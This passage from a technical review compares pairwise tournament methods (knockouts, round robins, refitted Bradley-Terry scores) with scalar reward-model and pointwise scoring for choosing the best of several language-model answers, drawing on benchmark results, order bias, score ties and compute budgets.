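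The round robin's advantage depends on the judge making different mistakes about different pairs. Score noise is also persistent, but an overrated response is overrated against every opponent, so adding opponents doesn't help. Repeating the comparison doesn't help either. If a judge adds fresh noise to the reward model's scores for the blue-sky answers in each comparison, it picks B over the better answer A 60% of the time, and the majority of 101 comparisons picks B about 98% of the time.

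### Counting wins

Chen and colleagues also propose a league, in which each candidate plays K randomly chosen opponents and the candidate with the highest win rate is selected. Their guarantee requires some correct answers to have an average win rate at least Δ above that of every incorrect answer. It can therefore hold even if the judge consistently gets some pairs wrong. It fails if an incorrect answer has an unusually high win rate, much as best-of-n fails when an incorrect answer is badly overrated.

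The bound is very loose. For Δ = 0.2 and 90% reliability, it requires roughly 2,400 candidates, each playing about as many matches. Much smaller tournaments were useful in practice. On GPQA, a full round robin between 16 candidates raised the accuracy of the Llama and Qwen mixture from 45% to 53%. Its results were usually close to those of a knockout with the same candidates. Accuracy leveled off once each candidate had met four or five of its 15 opponents.

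Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, prove a guarantee for a full round robin when every response is either good or bad. They train a model to compare two responses, run it once on every pair, and return the response with the most wins. Suppose there are G good and B bad responses, and the model picks the good response in every good–bad pair. Each good response then wins at least B matches, while each bad response wins at most B − 1 because it can beat only other bad responses. The response with the most wins must therefore be good.

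The trained model has to be extremely accurate to make such a clean sweep likely. If one response in five is good and the developer wants 90% reliability, the theorem requires 15 candidates, which form 105 pairs. It also requires that fewer than one random pair in 2,100 is a good–bad pair that the model misjudges.

Under the same assumption, a knockout would also return a good response, with 14 comparisons instead of 105, because only another good response could eliminate a good one. The round robin's extra comparisons help when the model makes a mistake. Suppose it wrongly prefers one bad response to one good response. That bad response has at most B wins. If there are at least three good responses, the mistake doesn't affect two of them, and the winner of the match between those two has at least B + 1 wins, so a good response still wins the round robin. In a knockout, the same mistake in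 the final would make the bad response the winner.

Hanneke and colleagues also give an example in which comparing pairs works but learning a reward and then selecting by it fails. The example covers only learned rewards that are 0 or 1, so it isn't an argument against ordinary reward models. They leave open whether a score that can take any value would succeed.

### Refitting scores to the results

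A system can also treat the match results as new data and fit a Bradley-Terry score to each candidate. *Joint Consistency* (2026) lists this among the standard ways to combine pairwise judgments, along with knockouts, counting wins and losses (Copeland's method), and Elo ratings, which change after every match. The fit doesn't require a particular match schedule, but with the two schedules discussed here it doesn't change the winner.

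In a full round robin, the best-fitting scores make each candidate's expected number of wins equal to its actual number:

sum over opponents j of σ(s_i − s_j) = wins of i

A candidate with a higher score has more expected wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by win count. In a knockout, the winner of each match has a higher fitted score than the loser. Every other candidate lost to the champion, either directly or through a chain of losses, so the champion has the highest fitted score.

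Refitting can change the winner when candidates have faced opponents of different strength, because it gives more credit for beating strong ones. This makes it useful for schedules between the two extremes:

| Method | Comparisons for 8 candidates | Comparisons for 64 candidates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one comparison per match | 7 | 63 | One wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate |
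| Knockout, best of three per match | 21 | 189 | Repeats don't remove persistent errors |
| Four opponents each, with refitted scores | 16 | 128 | Assumes that a single score per candidate explains the verdicts |
| Full round robin, counting wins | 28 | 2,016 | Cost, and easy wins over weak candidates |

Guan and Du choose a knockout because it needs the fewest matches, but they acknowledge that a difficult draw can eliminate a strong candidate early. With 64 candidates, a full round robin needs 32 times as many matches as a knockout. A developer could instead use those matches to play each knockout match 32 times, which would make fresh noise almost irrelevant but would not remove any persistent errors.

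## What do experiments show about pairwise selection against scalar scores?

In most published experiments, a language model picks better answers when it compares candidates side by side than when it scores each one alone. But few of these experiments isolate the effect of reading the candidates together, because they usually change other things too, such as which model judges, how often it judges and whether scores can tie.

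### Tournaments against trained reward models

Guan and Du ran the broadest test. Three language models each wrote 8 answers to every problem in five sets. Two sets were competition math (AIME and HMMT), and a third was multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The fourth was a chess task that asks for any legal move of a given piece. The fifth asks for the best chess move, and a chess engine rates the answer in pawns.

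In their knockout, a small language model compares two answers on five aspects, such as logical soundness and factual accuracy, and the answer with more votes advances. They compared this with taking the most common answer, with best-of-8 using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and with approval voting, in which the same small model approves or rejects each answer separately on the same five aspects. They also ran a generic knockout, in which they asked the small model five times which answer was better.

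| Answers by | Selection method | AIME, % | HMMT, % | HLE, % | Legal move, % | Best move, pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most common answer | 96.7 | 50.5 | 48.0 | 99.0 | 0.03 |
| | Reward model | 97.3 | 50.5 | 43.3 | 98.0 | 0.11 |
| | Approval voting | 96.7 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 97.3 | 0.06 |
| | Generic knockout | 95.3 | 49.5 | 43.3 | 96.7 | 0.09 |
| | Aspect knockout | 98.0 | 54.8 | 49.7 | 98.7 | 0.17 |
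| GPT-5.2 | Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 | 1.87 |
| | Reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 | 1.67 |
| | Approval voting | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 | 1.86 |
| | Generic knockout | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 | 1.52 |
| | Aspect knockout | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 | 1.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | Most common answer | 21.3 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 0.59 |
| | Reward model | 24.0 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 0.58 |
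| | Approval voting | 28.7 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 0.68 |
| | Aspect knockout | 31.3 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 1.22 |

The aspect knockout beat the most common answer, the reward model and approval voting in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Its lead over approval voting was statistically significant in 7 of the 10 combinations that Guan and Du tested. They report no significance test against the reward model.

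The generic knockout did much worse. It lost to the reward model in six of ten combinations, beat it in three and tied in one, and it lost to approval voting in nine. So reading both answers together was not enough to beat a good scalar reward model. With GPT-5.2's answers, replacing approvals with comparisons on the same aspects added 2 to 8 percentage points on the four tasks with right answers. Replacing the generic question with aspects within a knockout added 4 to 13 points.

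Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, trained a pairwise judge that also reasons in writing before it marks each of the two solutions as correct or incorrect. The judge has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 432,000 comparisons of math solutions. In knockout tournaments over 16 to 64 candidates, it picked a correct answer for 73.0% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard math test, averaged over three language models. The best of seven scalar reward models reached 66.3%, and taking the most common answer reached 69.4%. On harder olympiad problems, the figures were 33.9%, 30.0% and 32.8%, in the same order.

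Liu and colleagues also tested a pairwise model that doesn't reason in writing. It got 62.4% on MATH-500 and 27.8% on the olympiad problems, below all three scalar models that rate whole solutions.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports a larger gap. Its 32-billion-parameter judge, which also reasons before each verdict, used knockouts to choose among 32 candidate answers to questions on general knowledge, math and science. It picked a correct answer 77.4% of the time, against 55.8% for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model. The researchers also trained a pairwise judge on the same data without reasoning and tested both judges on single pairs from RewardBench. In the reasoning category, the judge without reasoning was right on 90.9% of pairs and the reasoning judge on 98.3%. In the chat category, the judge without reasoning did slightly better. Much of the 22-point lead over the scalar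 model may therefore come from reasoning before answering, which a scalar model doesn't do, rather than from comparing answers in pairs.

### The same model judging one answer or two

Using one model in both roles removes the difference in ability. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models score their own solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. Each model wrote 16 solutions per problem. In the pairwise version, a solution's final score is its share of wins, weighted toward matches the judge rated as lopsided.

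On a set of programming contest problems, pairwise judging raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 66.1% to 73.3% and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 39.4% to 46.1%. On 300 real software bugs with 8 candidate fixes each, Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 33.3% with pairwise judging, 28.3% with pointwise judging, and 26.3% by submitting the first fix.

Singh and colleagues also trained the Qwen model to write and judge code together, once with pairwise judging and once with pointwise. The pairwise version scored 6.5 to 7.3 points higher on three benchmarks, but it had also become better at writing solutions. That improvement alone added about 6 points on the programming contest problems, so selection may explain little of the 7.3-point lead there.

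A widely quotable figure comes from Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*. They took 500 pairs of programs, each with one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Pairwise judging was right on 86% of pairs and pointwise judging on 59%. These two figures measure different things, though. A pairwise verdict is right half the time by luck, while the pointwise judge had to accept the working program *and* reject the broken one. It accepted 96.4% of working programs and rejected 62.2% of broken ones, and these rates are enough to work out the rest:

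| Pointwise verdicts on a pair | Share of pairs | Result if the judge had to pick one |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the working program, rejects the broken one | 59.2% | Right |
| Accepts both | 37.2% | Coin toss |
| Rejects both | 3.0% | Coin toss |
| Rejects the working program, accepts the broken one | 0.6% | Wrong |

If coin tosses broke the ties, the pointwise judge would pick the working program 79% of the time, and pairwise judging would lead by 7 points rather than 27. Almost all the remaining pointwise errors come from ties, which a graded score might have broken.

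Liu and colleagues trained a pointwise version of their judge on the same problems with the same computing budget. It judged 62.3% of solutions correctly, compared with 67.3% for the pairwise version. Part of that gap may come from a hint in the test pairs, because the two solutions always had different final answers and so at most one could be right. When selecting among 64 candidates, the pairwise judge got 79.2% of the 500 problems right. Discarding the solutions that the pointwise judge rejected and taking the most common remaining answer got 78.6%, or three fewer problems.

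### Ties in judge scores

Language models tend to use only a few values of a rating scale. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the pointwise judge gave 12 of 16 programs a perfect 10, and the program selected was too slow to pass.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much such ties worsen a judge's choices. GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of pairs tied. Its picks achieved 21% of the possible gain over a random choice, a share Landesberg calls recovery. For example, if a random answer is worth 0.70 on average and the best one 0.80, a judge whose picks average 0.72 has a recovery of 20%.

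The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good answers, and that doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery when choosing between two answers rose from 21% to 61%. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores had tied but the reference labels favored one answer, GPT-5 picked that answer in direct comparison 78.5% of the time.

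Landesberg rounded the scores to 20 levels, found no change, and concludes that coarseness is not the whole problem. But the scores already had about 20 levels, so this test can't show whether finer scores would have done as well as comparisons. A more informative test averaged five ratings of each answer on 500 prompts. This cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking ties this way seems to recover only a small part of the advantage of comparisons.

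Guan and Du's approval voting has the same weakness. Five votes give only six possible totals, so at least two of the 8 answers must tie, and a coin toss settles any tie for first place. Some of the aspect knockout's lead over approval voting could therefore come from its finer resolution.

This explanation doesn't apply to trained reward models. Their scores are real numbers that almost never tie, and *Discretizing Reward Models* found that these models more often give different scores to equally good answers.

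### Judging effort

Pairwise selection often uses more computing, but the method with more of it doesn't always win:

| Experiment | Pointwise judging per problem | Pairwise judging per problem | Pointwise result | Pairwise result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and Du, legal moves by GPT-5.2 | 40 calls | 70 calls | 62% correct | 70% correct |
| Singh and colleagues, code by Qwen | 32 calls, 32 candidates | 48 calls, 16 candidates | about 33% correct | 45% correct |
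| Zhou and colleagues, hard programming problems | 280 calls | 40 calls | 26% correct | 23% correct |
| Landesberg, four answers judged by GPT-5 | 4 calls | 6 calls | 80% recovery | 69% recovery |

A pairwise call also needs more input because the judge reads two answers. In Guan and Du's knockout, judges compare the answers in each of 7 matches on five aspects and in two orders, so they read 140 answers, compared with 40 in approval voting. When the answers are much longer than the problem, that is about 3.5 times as much input. The knockout is also slower because its three rounds must run in sequence, while approval votes can all run at once.

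Singh and colleagues come closest to giving both methods a fair budget. They fixed the total at 64 calls, including those used to generate solutions, and pairwise judging still outperformed pointwise scoring by 12 points. However, the pointwise version used its extra calls to generate more candidates rather than to rate the same ones again. This gave it more chances to find a right answer but also more wrong answers to reject.

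Zhou and colleagues compared pointwise and pairwise selection on 64 hard problems, with both methods choosing from the same 20 programs for each problem. A random pick was right 11% of the time. Fourteen yes-or-no verdicts on each program raised this by 15 percentage points, while 40 comparisons in total raised it by 12. That is a large gain for 40 calls, but nobody reports how much 40 pointwise calls would have gained.

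Zhou and colleagues also compared the two methods after improving the candidates. Their full system rewrites programs using criticism from the comparisons, then makes a final selection with 100 comparisons. It solved 50% of the hard problems, compared with 36% for a random pick from its final pool. The pointwise alternative revised each program six times through self-revision, then collected 160 verdicts. It solved 41%, compared with 33% for a random pick. Zhou and colleagues attribute the whole 9-point difference to selection, although 3 points come from a better pool. Selection added 14 points with comparisons and 8 with pointwise verdicts, which still favors comparisons if the two pools offered the same room for improvement.

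Repeating the same comparison helps less than it would if the judge's errors were independent. With independent errors, a judge that is right 80% of the time would be right 94% of the time by majority vote over five verdicts. In Guan and Du's generic knockout, taking five verdicts per match instead of one raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.2 points. On the legal-move task with GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.7%, although 80% of the problems had at least one right answer among the candidates. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, taking eight verdicts per match instead of one added at most half a point on math problems.

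Most of the errors in these experiments therefore seem to persist when the judge compares the same pair again. Asking about different aspects helped more, presumably because it changed the errors instead of resampling them. In theory, a knockout has an advantage because it averages out fresh noise over several rounds, but that doesn't look like the main source of the measured gains.

### Order bias

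Pairwise judging adds an error that pointwise judging can't have, because the verdict may depend on which answer comes first. Guan and Du measured how often their judges preferred the first answer:

| Answers by | Judge | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-mini | 46% | 68% |

When GPT-5-mini compared two answers to HMMT problems, it chose the first 35% of the time if GPT-5.2 had written both and 68% of the time if Qwen3-8B had. The direction of the position bias depends on the answers, so a developer can't measure it once and subtract it.

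Guan and Du correct for order bias by asking in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. Zhou and colleagues instead show each pair once in a random order. This needs no extra calls and favors no candidate in advance, but it leaves the bias in the data as noise. Comparing each candidate with more opponents in random order would gradually average out this noise, but repeating a comparison in the same order wouldn't remove it.

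### How reliable are the matches, and does the format matter?

In matches between a right and a wrong answer, Guan and Du's five-aspect vote chose the right one 78% to 92% of the time, with the lowest rate on HLE and the highest on legal chess moves. They also checked every set of three answers for cycles under each aspect, and found that the preferences were transitive in 89% to 98% of cases.

A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would be transitive on 75% of triples and produce cycles on the other 25%, so this near-perfect rate is less impressive than it sounds. The cycles that Guan and Du observed could come from noise in comparing answers of similar quality rather than from consistently circular preferences. Repeating the comparisons on the same triples would distinguish the two explanations, but Guan and Du don't report doing so.

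They also tested how much the bracket matters by running each knockout with five random brackets. The largest spread was 4.3 points, on HMMT, which has only 93 problems. On HMMT with GPT-5.2's answers, the worst bracket scored 36.6%, the same as approval voting. In the other nine combinations of model and task, even the worst bracket beat approval voting. These scores are averages over whole problem sets, so the bracket may change the answer to many individual problems while the gains and losses cancel.

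On legal chess moves by GPT-5.2, more matches meant better selection:

| Selection from 8 candidates | Matches | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0 | 57.3% |
| Single knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss system (three rounds between candidates with similar records) | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination (out after two losses) | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Full round robin | 28 | 75.7% |
| Perfect selection | | 80.0% |

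Guan and Du found that a single knockout captures about 70% of the round robin's gain over a random pick, with a quarter of the matches. The ranking of formats varies by task, though. For choosing GPT-5.2's best chess move, the single knockout did slightly better than double elimination and the Swiss system. *Reward Reasoning Model* found that Elo ratings from a round robin beat a knockout over 8 candidates by no more than 0.3 points.

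Between the extremes, the choice of opponents can matter. With 48 comparisons among 16 programs, Singh and colleagues solved 76.3% of the 131 test problems by matching programs with similar records and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems.

Zhou and colleagues compare programs in random pairs and refit Bradley-Terry scores to the results, counting a tie as half a win for each program. They compare each program with only 4 of the 19 others during the rewriting rounds and with 10 in the final selection. They don't report a test of whether refitting picks better programs than counting wins.

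Zhou and colleagues studied how to divide a budget of model calls between generating programs and comparing them. For each of 10 hard problems, they generated 40 programs, had the judge compare all 780 pairs, and simulated smaller tournaments from the recorded verdicts. With 120 calls, the best division was 20 programs and 100 comparisons. The best number of programs grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.6, so doubling the budget to 240 calls would raise it to about 30. Zhou and colleagues take this as a reason to spend extra budget on broader sampling. But by these figures, about 110 of the 120 extra calls would go to comparisons, because the new programs must be compared too.

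### Where scores did as well or better

The last row of the judging-effort table comes from Landesberg's strictest test, in which the judge compared all six pairs among four answers. Pointwise scoring had higher recovery than pairwise comparison with both judges, at 80% versus 69% with GPT-5 and 26% versus 12% with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. The comparisons also used at least about twice as many tokens.

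This is hard to reconcile with Landesberg's other results. On 3,741 prompts with four answers each, counting wins in an incomplete set of GPT-5's comparisons gave 51% recovery, against 21% for its pointwise scores. The strict test covered only 40 prompts for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-5's pointwise scores gave 80% recovery there, far above the 21% in the main benchmark. The strict test is a reason not to assume that comparisons always help, but it isn't strong evidence that they hurt.

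A better judge can also make pointwise scoring more effective. On a shared sample of about 500 prompts, Landesberg found that recovery from pointwise scores ranged from 19% with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to 69% with GPT-5.2.

On RewardBench, where each item is a single pair, the Skywork scalar model that lost badly in the 32-candidate test was right 94.3% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge was right 91.2% of the time, or 91.9% with 16 votes. The scalar model's lead came from chat and safety, while the two were about even on reasoning. Scalar scores thus seem most competitive for predicting what people prefer, which is what scalar models are usually trained on, rather than for judging whether a long solution contains a mistake.

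Zhou and colleagues found a related limit when they ran their full system on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Over two rounds of rewriting, the share of questions where the top-ranked answer was right fell from 58.5% to 54.3%, although the share of right answers in the pool didn't fall. Accuracy rose in math, biology and physics, but fell from 75% to 50% on the 8 humanities and social science questions and from 70% to 40% on the 10 questions in a mixed category. They attribute these drops to less clear standards of correctness, but with so few questions, a few answers account for the whole drop. They also didn't run a pointwise judge on these questions, and it might have done just as badly.

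### The missing comparison

No study varies only whether the judge sees one answer or two. Such an experiment would use the same judge, candidates and number of tokens in both conditions, with the pointwise tokens going to repeated ratings on a fine scale. Singh and colleagues could easily add another useful condition, because their judge already rates each answer from 1 to 10 when it sees a pair. Averaging those ratings instead of counting wins would show how much of the gain comes from reading the answers together and how much from the tournament.

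None of these studies tried rescoring the surviving answers after each round of a tournament. In theory, this beats a bracket if the judge is as accurate when scoring one answer as when comparing two. The experiments also rarely repeat a comparison with the answers in the same order and report how often the verdict changes. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of a judge's error further rounds could remove.
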